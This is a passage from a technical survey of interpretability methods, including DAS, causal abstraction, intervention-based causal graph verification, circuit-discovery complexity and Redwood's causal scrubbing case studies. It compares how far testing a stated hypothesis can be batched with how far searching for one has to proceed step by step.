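A researcher who states an alignment before testing it can't have fitted it to the test. DAS picks the rotation that works best on its training pairs, so its score on those pairs is likely to be too high. A fair test keeps the rotation fixed and uses pairs that weren't used in the search.

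The main results in the 2023 paper are scores on training data, although the researchers also generated test pairs. Relying on training scores probably matters little for the network that compares objects, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable parameters, far too few to memorise 640,000 pairs. A perfect training score is much weaker evidence for BERT, because a full rotation of its 768 coordinates has almost 300,000 parameters and the researchers trained it on at most 24,000 examples.

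The BERT experiment also shows how a hypothesis with a perfect score can mislead. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, with "taxi" in one and "car" in the other, for example. DAS found coordinates that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. The researchers then froze that rotation and used a second one to search within those coordinates. The coordinates split almost perfectly into a part for each word, with an IIA of about 97%, so BERT was apparently storing the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the object network scored about 50%, which supports the claim that this network really represents "same" or "different".

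The inner search had to run after the outer one because it started from the outer search's result. But the researchers had made it a standard step of their procedure, so nobody needed to come up with a new idea after seeing the scores.

### When no single algorithm fits

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied a case in which every informative hypothesis partly failed. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to test seven hypotheses at each layer. Three were that the layer holds one of the numbers separately, and three were that it holds the sum of two of them. The seventh was only that the layer holds the total, which doesn't explain the steps of the addition.

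Up to layer 4, the numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the model had added them all. Between those layers, only the uninformative hypothesis scored 100%. The sum of the first two numbers did better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number when it processes the second.

The researchers suspected that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs, so they let a combined hypothesis use a different algorithm for each group of inputs. To find the groups, they ran the swaps in both directions between every pair of the 1,000 inputs, for each hypothesis, and stored the results. A simple procedure then grouped the inputs that agreed best with one another under some hypothesis, stopped before the average IIA fell below a chosen threshold, and repeated this with the remaining inputs. This search follows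 fixed rules and uses only the stored results, so all the swaps could run as one batch.

Combining hypotheses helped most when the researchers required near-perfect agreement. On a second task with 64 logical expressions, they measured how many inputs an informative hypothesis could cover with an IIA of 100%. In the cases they highlight, single hypotheses covered half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, combining made no difference because single hypotheses already covered every input.

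These gains need some caution because the procedure used the same swaps to choose inputs that agreed and to compute the score. It also lists inputs without explaining why the network would treat them differently. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a related method that looks for sets of inputs on which an alignment holds for every pair. Here too, somebody still has to work out what the inputs in a set have in common.

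Pîslar and colleagues present the combined hypotheses as a response to the partial scores in the middle layers. They could have scored these hypotheses with the same stored swaps if they had thought of them at the start, so the delay came from generating the hypotheses rather than from testing them.

### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

DAS uses rotations, which assumes that a network stores each variable along straight directions in its activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, and proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network, under five assumptions:

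- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can compute from the activations whatever value the algorithm would compute from the input. After a swap, the map can turn the result into activations that make the network give the predicted output. The map is carrying out the algorithm's computation, so a perfect IIA gives no information about how the network does the task.

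The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and finding it might require unlimited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps in practice, using small reversible neural networks in place of rotations. On the task with four objects, rotations scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the 2023 experiments. The more flexible maps scored close to perfect in every layer, and even reached more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights. But for an algorithm that only copies the first object, every kind of map stayed near 50%, which the researchers attribute to the maps still being too small.

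They also tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size and, less exactly, to two small trained models that never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

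Sutter and colleagues computed the scores on held-out pairs, so ordinary held-out data doesn't solve the problem. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, which showed that the maps didn't generalize to new names. The new pairs have to differ from the training pairs in a way that the claimed mechanism should handle, and a researcher has to choose that difference.

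*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem in its reply to this objection. It compares the result to older philosophical arguments that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. It keeps the loose definition of implementing an algorithm, but adds that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. For instance, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by working out "same" or "different", the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down. An artificial map is unlikely to extend to arrows, because it has little to do with how the system works.

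Another response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly, but otherwise they know of no principled way to choose a map. According to the reply, as of 2025 nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although there are examples in small networks trained from scratch.

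Linear maps can also make a false hypothesis pass the test. Sutter and others reported in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the swaps work on held-out sentences. They also proved that pure rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

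Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds 27 and 64, it might represent the carried 1 as a separate variable. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to succeed. Replacing the carry with the value from a sum that has no carry should change 91 to 81, and the swaps had this kind of effect on held-out sums. But when the researchers removed the two coordinates, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them to add, even though they could control the answer. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because other components may have taken over.

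They could run this check only after the search had found the coordinates to remove. Anyone who knows about the problem can now plan the check from the start, but a high IIA alone would have given no reason to think of it.

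## Mathematical results on the cost of finding a causal structure and of checking one

In the examples so far, researchers could plan the tests of a stated hypothesis in advance, but they often had to search for the hypothesis in steps. The theory of learning causal graphs by intervention defines finding and checking a graph precisely enough to measure this difference exactly, by counting the experiments each one takes. Researchers developed the theory mostly for fields such as biology and economics, not for neural networks.

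### Finding a causal graph and checking one

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops (a directed acyclic graph, or DAG). Observations alone can identify which variables are directly linked, but usually not the direction of every arrow. If X and Y rise together, for example, either may cause the other. Observations do reveal the directions of two arrows that meet at the same node when the two causes have no direct link between them. The graphs that fit the observations form a finite list of candidates.

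An intervention forces a variable to take some value. In the theory, intervening on one variable reveals the direction of every edge attached to it, and it may then be possible to deduce the directions of other edges. Suppose an edge runs from A to B, another connects B and C, and none connects A and C. The edge between B and C must then run from B to C, because the observations would already have shown if both edges pointed into B.

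Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022) distinguish two problems in *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*. In the search problem, a researcher tries to find the true graph among the candidates with as few interventions as possible. In the verification problem, an expert names one candidate, and the researcher checks whether it is the true graph. A verifying set for a graph is a set of interventions that would determine the direction of every arrow if that graph were the true one. The verification number is the size of the smallest such set.

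A researcher can choose every intervention in a verifying set in advance, without waiting for any results, because the expert's graph predicts the result of each one. If any result differs from its prediction, the expert is wrong. If all of them match, the arrows they reveal, together with those that follow by logic, make up exactly the expert's graph, so no other candidate remains.

An edge is covered if the two nodes it joins have the same direct causes, apart from each other. Reversing a covered edge gives another graph that fits the observations equally well, so an intervention has to settle its direction. Choo and colleagues also prove that a set of interventions is a verifying set exactly when, for every covered edge, at least one intervention changes one end of the edge but not the other. If each intervention changes a single node, an efficient algorithm can find the smallest verifying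 set.

### A path of fifteen nodes

Suppose 15 variables form a row, with an arrow between each pair of neighbours, and no two arrows point to the same variable. Then one variable, the root, has no cause, and all arrows point away from it. Any of the 15 variables could be the root, so there are 15 candidate graphs. Each intervention changes one variable.

Someone guesses that node 5 is the root. In the guessed graph, only the edges from node 5 to nodes 4 and 6 are covered, and intervening on node 5 reveals the true direction of both. The guess is right if both edges point away from node 5. Otherwise, the root lies on the side of the edge that points towards it. The verification number is 1 because this single intervention is enough to check the guess, while observational data alone fit all 15 candidates.

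Without a guess, a researcher can start in the middle. Intervening on node 8 shows whether the root is node 8, one of the seven nodes to its left or one of the seven to its right. A second intervention, in the middle of the remaining seven, leaves at most three candidates. A third, on the middle candidate, identifies the root. Two interventions aren't always enough, because the first may leave seven or more candidates and the second three or more, whichever nodes the researcher picks.

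Suppose the researcher has to choose every intervention before seeing any result. If the batch leaves out two neighbours, such as nodes 6 and 7, the researcher can't tell which of them is the root, because the candidate graph rooted at one differs from the graph rooted at the other only in the direction of the arrow between them. The batch must therefore include at least one end of each of the 14 edges. Each node touches at most two edges, so the batch needs at least seven nodes, and nodes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 are enough.

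A two-round compromise is also possible. The researcher first intervenes on nodes 4, 8 and 12 together, which leaves at most three neighbouring candidates, and then intervenes on the middle one.

| Task | Rounds | Interventions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Check a guess | 1 | 1 |
| Find the root, one intervention at a time | 3 | 3 |
| Find the root in two rounds | 2 | 4 |
| Find the root with one batch | 1 | 7 |

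If every round takes a day, the batch finds the root in one day with seven interventions, while the step-by-step search takes three days and three interventions.

### Trading rounds for interventions

No search can use fewer interventions than the verification number of the true graph, because a search that finds the direction of every arrow has also verified the result. Choo and colleagues prove that a step-by-step search can stay within a factor of order log n of that number, where n is the number of nodes. Their method picks a group of nodes that are all linked to one another and whose removal splits the graph into parts of at most half its size. It intervenes on each node in the group, then repeats this on every part that still has arrows of unknown direction. Each round uses at most twice as many interventions as the verification number, and after about log₂ n rounds every direction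 is known.

Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, ask what happens when a researcher can afford only r rounds. They imagine a laboratory that can run many experiments at once but loses time whenever the scientists have to meet and choose the next ones. Up to a constant factor, their method needs at most

m × n^(1/m) × ν

interventions, where ν is the verification number and m is the smaller of r and log₂ n.

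With one round (m = 1), the formula gives n × ν. The path has ν = 1, so the bound grows in proportion to n, as does the exact number for one batch, about n/2. With log₂ n rounds, n^(1/m) is always 2, so the formula gives 2 × log₂ n × ν, which matches the step-by-step search. More rounds than that don't improve the guarantee.

For a path of 1,024 nodes, the formula gives 1,024 for one round, 64 for two, and 20 for either five or ten. The formula holds only up to a constant factor, so these are not exact counts, but they show that most of the saving comes from the first few extra rounds. Choo and Shiragur also prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

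Their example of a path with 100 nodes shows how two rounds can save so many interventions. The researcher first intervenes on every tenth node. If the root is node 42, these ten interventions settle the direction of every arrow except those between nodes 41 and 49, and four more settle the rest. The total is 14, compared with 50 in a single batch and at most six if the researcher intervenes on one node at a time.

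### When the gap shrinks or disappears

The path is an extreme case. Suppose instead that each of the 15 nodes is linked to every other. A batch that works for every candidate must include at least one end of every edge, so it can leave out only one node and needs 14 interventions. Checking a correct guess takes seven, because the covered edges are the 14 arrows between consecutive nodes in the causal order, which again form a path. A step-by-step search needs at least those seven, so it can save at most half of the batch's interventions.

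The gap also depends on how many nodes one experiment may change. Intervening on a group of nodes together reveals the direction of every arrow between the group and the rest of the graph. On the path, forcing all the even-numbered nodes together reveals the direction of all 14 arrows, so one experiment finds the root without any guess. Choo and colleagues cite a general result for experiments that are all chosen in advance, with no limit on group size. The number needed is log₂ ω, rounded up, where ω is the size of the largest set of nodes that are all linked to one another. That is one experiment for any path and four for the graph in which all 15 nodes are linked to one another.

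Combining interventions doesn't close the gap in every problem. Group testing looks for d faulty items among n by testing groups, and a test is positive if the group contains at least one faulty item. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) uses this idea to find the causes of software failures by changing several conditions at once, and explains that about d × log₂ n tests suffice if each group can depend on earlier results. A fixed batch may need nearly d² × log n tests, according to *Group Testing in Arbitrary Hypergraphs and Related Combinatorial Structures* (2023). The two numbers are of the same order for a single faulty item, and the difference grows with the number of faulty items.

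*Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem closer to interpretability, in which the researcher knows the graph but not how each node responds to its causes. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a circuit in a simulator, builds it, and checks the simulator's predictions by fixing some voltages or cutting some wires. If every node has few direct causes and hidden common causes are limited, the number of interventions needs to grow only with log n, and the engineer can choose them all in advance. The test is then right with probability at least 2/3, both when the circuit matches the simulator exactly and when it differs by more than a chosen amount under some intervention.

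If the simulator is wrong, the engineer can learn an accurate model of the circuit, again with a fixed batch of about log n interventions but with more measurements for each. Acharya and colleagues prove that choosing these interventions one by one would not help substantially in the worst case. So when the graph is known, even learning the model doesn't have to be sequential.

### What carries over to neural networks

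None of these papers applies its theorems to interpretability, so the comparison is only an analogy. The analogy works best for verification, because a fully stated mechanism, like an expert's graph, predicts the result of each experiment, so the experiments can run in parallel. It works less well for search, for several reasons.

Researchers already know a neural network's graph and want a simpler description of it, which *Mechanistic?* (2024) calls a faithful simplification of the true causal model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any network fits a trivial model in which a single hidden variable computes the whole output. Researchers therefore also have to decide how much detail they want, which they don't have to do to determine the arrows in a causal graph.

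Interventions on a network also take little time, so researchers may prefer to run them all in one batch even when most turn out to be unnecessary, at least until the number grows very large. The difference between three interventions and seven matters more in medicine, where each one may be a clinical trial.

Choo and colleagues assume unlimited data, so every intervention reveals its arrows without error. With limited data, it can help to adapt the sampling to the results. *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) starts with no data, chooses each intervention based on the earlier results, and stops when the evidence reaches a required level of confidence. The most informative mix of interventions depends on the unknown graph, so the method keeps estimating the graph and adjusting the mix. In a deterministic network, repeating a run gives the same result, so sampling error comes only from the choice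 of inputs.

The most important difference is that the theory starts with a complete list of candidates. The 15 possible roots of the path and the rule of testing the middle node are both known in advance. The theory therefore compares a batch of tests with a search that follows a fixed rule, and doesn't cover open-ended search. Matching every prediction is also weaker evidence for an explanation of a network, because an unlisted explanation may fit equally well.

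### Searches that take too much computation

A search can also be difficult because it takes too much computation, no matter how many experiments run at once. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this for multi-layer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, treating a circuit as a set of neurons. Their results are for the worst case, the hardest networks of a given size.

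One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input when all other neurons are removed. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Here, checking takes one run of the circuit and one of the network.

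Finding a circuit is harder still if it has to match the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is larger than NP. If they are right, no fast method can check every proposed circuit, because such a method would put the problem in NP. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, for example, a circuit could match the network on all but one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Checking a circuit is therefore much easier than finding one when the claim concerns a single input, but it can also be hard when the claim covers every input.

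Another of their results concerns only checking. The claim to be checked is that the output on a given input stays the same whenever up to k neurons from a certain group are removed. One such removal that changes the output disproves the claim, but proving it may require ruling out a huge number of combinations. The problem is coNP-complete, which means roughly that "no" answers are easy to confirm and "yes" answers are not. It is manageable for small groups, since a researcher could test all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 neurons.

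Finding small circuits remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit is allowed to be somewhat larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues identify an easier problem, which is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit that works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and consider the circuits that keep only the first m of them. The full network works and an empty circuit fails, so at some point adding one neuron turns a failing circuit into a working one. For 1,000 neurons, repeatedly halving the search range finds such a point with about ten tests in sequence, whereas a parallel search would test all 999 intermediate circuits at once. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

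None of these hardness results shows that the experiments must be done in sequence. A network with 300 neurons has more possible circuits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so testing them all would take too much work, but no test depends on the result of another. Halving a path, by contrast, takes very little work but requires several steps in sequence.

Trained networks may also be easier to analyse than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they think the unreliable results of existing circuit-finding methods are evidence against it.

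### Circuits with provable guarantees

Most tests of a circuit use a finite sample of inputs, so the circuit could fail on an input just outside the sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) check every input in a continuous region, using software that proves properties of neural networks. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use the software to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. A similar construction covers a continuous range of replacement activations for the components outside the circuit. Once a researcher has specified the circuit, the region and the permitted difference, there is only one statement to prove or disprove, so the researcher doesn't have to choose any further experiments.

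They compared this with ordinary sampling on four small image-recognition tasks. For handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the network throughout the region, while all the circuits found with proofs did, by construction. The circuits found with proofs were only slightly larger, with 16 neurons on average instead of 13, but each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for sampling.

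Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. Their toy network shows why removing one component at a time may not be enough to test minimality. The network has two components that carry the same signal and cancel each other out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so both seem necessary, but the circuit still works when both are removed.

| Guarantee | What it means | How to obtain it for n components |
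|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one known component is necessary | About log n tests, by halving |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | Up to about n² tests, in repeated passes |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | About n tests in one pass, if adding components never breaks a working circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Tests of many groups, in parallel |

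The first three methods are fixed-rule searches, because each test starts from the circuit left by the earlier tests. The last method uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the network. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, every working circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if A alone is a blocking set, and B and C together are another, every working circuit must include A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components.

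The algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, and so on, and computes the smallest circuit that includes a member of each set found so far. If that circuit passes the proof, it is the smallest possible. All tests of groups of the same size can run in parallel. In a network with 20 components, a researcher could test all 1,350 groups of up to three in one batch. This method gives the strongest guarantee and is the easiest to run in parallel, but it was the slowest in the experiments because the total work was so large.

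These proofs only localise a behaviour, and they are still limited to small networks. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof and verification techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, tested on models as large as GPT-2 Small. Circuit-finding methods often give a different circuit when a few examples in the dataset change. Anani and colleagues create many smaller datasets by deleting examples at random, then run any existing circuit-finding method on each. They keep components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits, drop those that nearly all exclude, and label the rest undecided. In practice, they leave the undecided components out of the circuit too.

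With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the decisions that reach the required majority stay the same under any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the original dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here, τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deleting each example. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5. The runs don't depend on one another, so they can be done in parallel, even if the method inside each run is a sequential search. The guarantee covers only the stability of the circuit. If the underlying method makes the same mistake on nearly every smaller dataset, the certified circuit will have that mistake too.

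## Records of investigations: how testing and revision alternated

Researchers who study a trained network have to come up with candidate explanations themselves. Redwood Research and its collaborators left detailed records of their investigations of a small network that checks parentheses, the attention heads that continue repeated text, and a circuit in GPT-2 Small that chooses between two names.

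Records of investigations show the order in which people worked, but not whether another order was possible. Researchers may run an experiment later only because they thought of it later. To judge whether a step depended on the one before, it helps to ask what the researchers already knew when they took it. The records are also tidier than the work was. Redwood's researchers, for example, wrote up their work on the repeated-text heads mainly to teach their method, and left out most of the exploration behind each hypothesis.

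### The parenthesis checker

This network is a transformer with three layers of two heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. Redwood's researchers had worked out most of the mechanism informally before they scored it with causal scrubbing.

A string of parentheses is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses (the count check) and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones (the nesting check). The network seemed to do the count check in heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the nesting check in head 2.1, where the first digit is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also seemed to check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, which is redundant because any string that passes the other two checks starts with one.

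The researchers plotted how strongly heads 2.0 and 2.1 pushed each string towards "balanced". The plot roughly matched the explanation, but head 2.0 also rejected about half of the strings that fail only the nesting check, which it should have accepted. So before computing any scores, they knew the explanation had gaps.

| Hypothesis | Score | Source of the new idea |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count check, head 2.1 the nesting check | 88% | Informal work |
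| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 93% | Informal work and plots of the heads' effects |
| Adds that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 | 88% | Informal work |
| Adds instead how head 2.1 checks each position | 77% | Informal work |
| Corrects what head 0.0 measures at each position | 84% | Closer study of head 0.0's attention |
| Combines the detailed accounts of both checks | 72% | The hypotheses above |

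The researchers could have scored most of these hypotheses in one batch, because the ideas came from earlier work. They remark that the first score of 88% alone would not have shown that anything was missing. They added the check on the first parenthesis because they already knew that head 2.0 rejects strings that start with a closing parenthesis.

It is less clear that the correction to head 0.0 had to follow the test. The head measures the share of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string, but it also attends somewhat to earlier positions, contrary to the assumption in the simpler account. The researchers may have looked more closely because of the 77% score, but they could have inspected the attention pattern at any time.

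One smaller revision came from a failure. The researchers swapped activations at one position at a time and looked for a pattern in the strings that had a high loss after the swap. This suggested that the marker at the end of each string carries information about the last parenthesis, which the hypothesis had not included. They could have planned the swaps in advance, but they needed to see the results to come up with this idea.

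### Why more detail lowered the score

The score fell from 93% to 72% as the hypothesis became more specific, because each added detail allows more swaps. Under the basic hypothesis, the test takes head 2.1's whole output from one other string that gives the same result on the nesting check. The detailed hypothesis specifies what the head receives at each position, so the test draws a separate string for every position. Small errors then add up quickly, because head 2.1 rejects a string if any position signals a problem.

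If each drawn string has a 2% chance of wrongly signalling a problem at its position, the chance of at least one false alarm over 40 positions is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. A description that is almost right at every position can therefore make the network reject more than half of the balanced strings. The errors in the two detailed accounts also added up, with 12% of the performance left unexplained by one, 16% by the other, and 28% by the combined hypothesis.

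In one case, researchers made their hypothesis more detailed by splitting the input to head 2.1 at each position into parts. Drawing the parts from different strings raised the score from 77% to 84%, but they concluded that the gain wasn't genuine. Mixing the parts had diluted the false alarms. The same hypothesis also allows all the parts to come from one string, and that test gives 77% again. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of another kind of false positive, in which errors on different inputs cancel out. Researchers who revise a hypothesis to raise its score can therefore make it worse.

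The scale makes the scores look better than they are. Only 26% of the strings balance, and a model that gave every string a 26% chance of balancing would have a loss of 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the combined hypothesis. On Redwood's scale, this constant guess would score 87%, well above the combined hypothesis. One reply from Redwood's side was that the scrubbed network stays very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and that adjusting its confidence would probably bring its loss below that of the constant guess.

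### Induction heads

The second investigation concerned a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. An attention head forms a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. It attends to positions where the key matches the query, and copies values from them. On the standard account of induction heads, the query and the value come directly from the tokens at their positions, and the key comes from a previous-token head in the first layer.

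The researchers found the heads by looking at attention patterns, then measured how much the induction heads help on text where repetition is likely to be useful. The model's loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. They defined these losses as scores of 100% and 0%, so the scores aren't comparable with those of the parenthesis checker. For each hypothesis, they tested the claims about queries, keys and values separately and then together.

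| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use three consecutive tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unchanged | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of the four as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
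| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The four tests of the standard account form a batch, and they also show that the account fails most in the queries. The low total didn't surprise the researchers. When they described the experiment to some of the people who developed the standard account, those people also guessed the result roughly correctly. So there was reason to look for a better hypothesis before the result came in.

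The researchers could have listed the next two revisions beforehand. The attention patterns they had used to find the heads already showed that many first-layer heads attend to the current token, which opens extra paths for queries and values. Earlier research had also mentioned matching on several tokens. The researchers chose how many tokens to match by trying different combinations of positions, which they could have done in a batch.

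The need to treat three heads specially would have been harder to foresee. When the model reads "Democratic", these heads attend to that word and to every earlier copy of it. In the first layer, all copies of a word carry the same information, so the effect is the same as attending only to the current one. But the revised hypotheses took the heads' attention patterns from another text, where the copies are in different places, which disrupted the heads. The patterns were visible from the start but became a problem only because of how the revised hypotheses described attention.

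Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unchanged brought the score to 91%, but the hypothesis then explained less of what they do. The researchers revised it to make a more specific claim and accepted a drop to 86%, because of their judgement about what counts as an explanation rather than because of a poor score.

In the last revision, the scores helped locate the problem. The keys scored 97% with the original previous-token head and 91% with the simplified version. The researchers read examples and found that this head often skips the previous token when that token is part of an apostrophe, and behaves unusually after "a" or "an". Probably no one would have listed these exceptions in advance, although a patient reader of attention patterns might have noticed them without any score.

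### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backwards

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that says Mary and John went to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and new findings can be compared with the known circuit.

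The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's activation only on its direct routes to a chosen target, excluding effects that pass through other heads. They took the replacement activation from the same sentence with three unrelated names.

The researchers first patched the route from each head to the output. Three heads strongly pushed the output toward the correct name, and two pushed it away. The three attended mostly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads. To test this, they calculated from each head's weights what it would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three, that name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

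The researchers next asked why these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". They patched the routes from earlier heads to the Name Movers' queries and found four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. They then searched for the inputs to those four and found four more heads that detect the repetition. Two of these were induction heads, so the researchers looked for the previous-token heads that induction heads depend on, and found two.

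Each of these sweeps is a batch, but its target came from the previous sweep. Wang and colleagues could instead have patched every connection at the start. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 patches per sentence. That is feasible, but patching connections one at a time could miss effects that appear only when several heads change together, whereas Wang and colleagues patched the routes to all the Name Movers at once.

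Working out what the heads do was more open-ended. The four steering heads attend to the second "John", so they might pass on the name itself or the position where it first occurred. The researchers built sentences that reversed one of these signals and kept the other. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. The researchers had to find the heads and form the two guesses before they could design this experiment.

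### Heads that take over when others are removed

The circuit had several heads for each job, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any. They knocked out all three Name Movers by replacing their activations with averages, but to their surprise, the gap between the model's scores for the two names shrank by only 5%. They repeated the first sweep on the damaged network and selected the eight heads that now had the most influence on the output, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these behave much like the originals, and the other four follow other patterns. They suggest that the model may have learned this backup behavior because training randomly switched off parts of it.

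For this step, the researchers had to identify the Name Movers before they could remove them together, and remove them before the sweep could show which heads take over. To cover every possibility in one batch, they would have had to remove each of the 487,344 sets of three heads and test the other 141 heads each time, about 69 million patches per sentence. They would also have had to know in advance to remove three heads. Now that researchers know about backups, they can make it a rule to remove each group of heads they find and repeat the sweep.

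An ordinary faithfulness test would not have revealed the backup heads. The researchers built a smaller circuit that left out both these heads and the heads that work against the correct name. Its average score gap was within 0.1 of the full network's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46.

They therefore added a stricter requirement, that the circuit and the network should still behave alike after losing the same heads. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only some. Removing any of ten random subsets, or any whole group of heads, produced only small differences. A step-by-step search, which kept adding whichever head increased the difference most, found subsets with differences of up to 3.09. This part of the verification was sequential, but it followed a fixed rule, and testing far more random subsets in one batch might have found similar failures.

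The researchers also used the finished circuit to design a new test. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The steering heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis hadn't covered, so the successful test left the researchers with a new behavior to explain.

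### Scores as a guide to the next revision

Redwood Research argues that researchers should use causal scrubbing to test each revision of a hypothesis as they work, not only at the end. Its researchers believe that it would have been much harder to reach such a precise hypothesis about induction heads with improvised tests. In both of their investigations, they scored each hypothesis on a batch, and the sequential step was using that score to decide whether to continue and where to look.

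This works only if the intermediate scores are meaningful. Shlegeris had already admitted that he no longer knew how to interpret them, and he added that explanations with such scores might be good enough for AI safety or too incomplete to be useful. In a later review of the work, he wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and that he thought it couldn't be done. In his view, the main contribution of causal scrubbing was the negative results that led Redwood to give up interpretability.

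In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt give another reason for their pessimism. Greenblatt had studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was", a choice that accounts for a relatively large part of their loss. He found a great many small rules, some of which adjusted the effects of others, and no clear way to write them all down. A researcher can correctly identify one of these rules by experiment and still miss most of what the model does.

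Redwood chose the parenthesis task, and Wang and colleagues chose the name task, partly because a simple algorithm can solve each one. If most behaviours are more like choosing between "is" and "was", explanations probably need more revision than these records show. Some of the extra work might not have to be sequential, though, since many people could look for separate rules at the same time.

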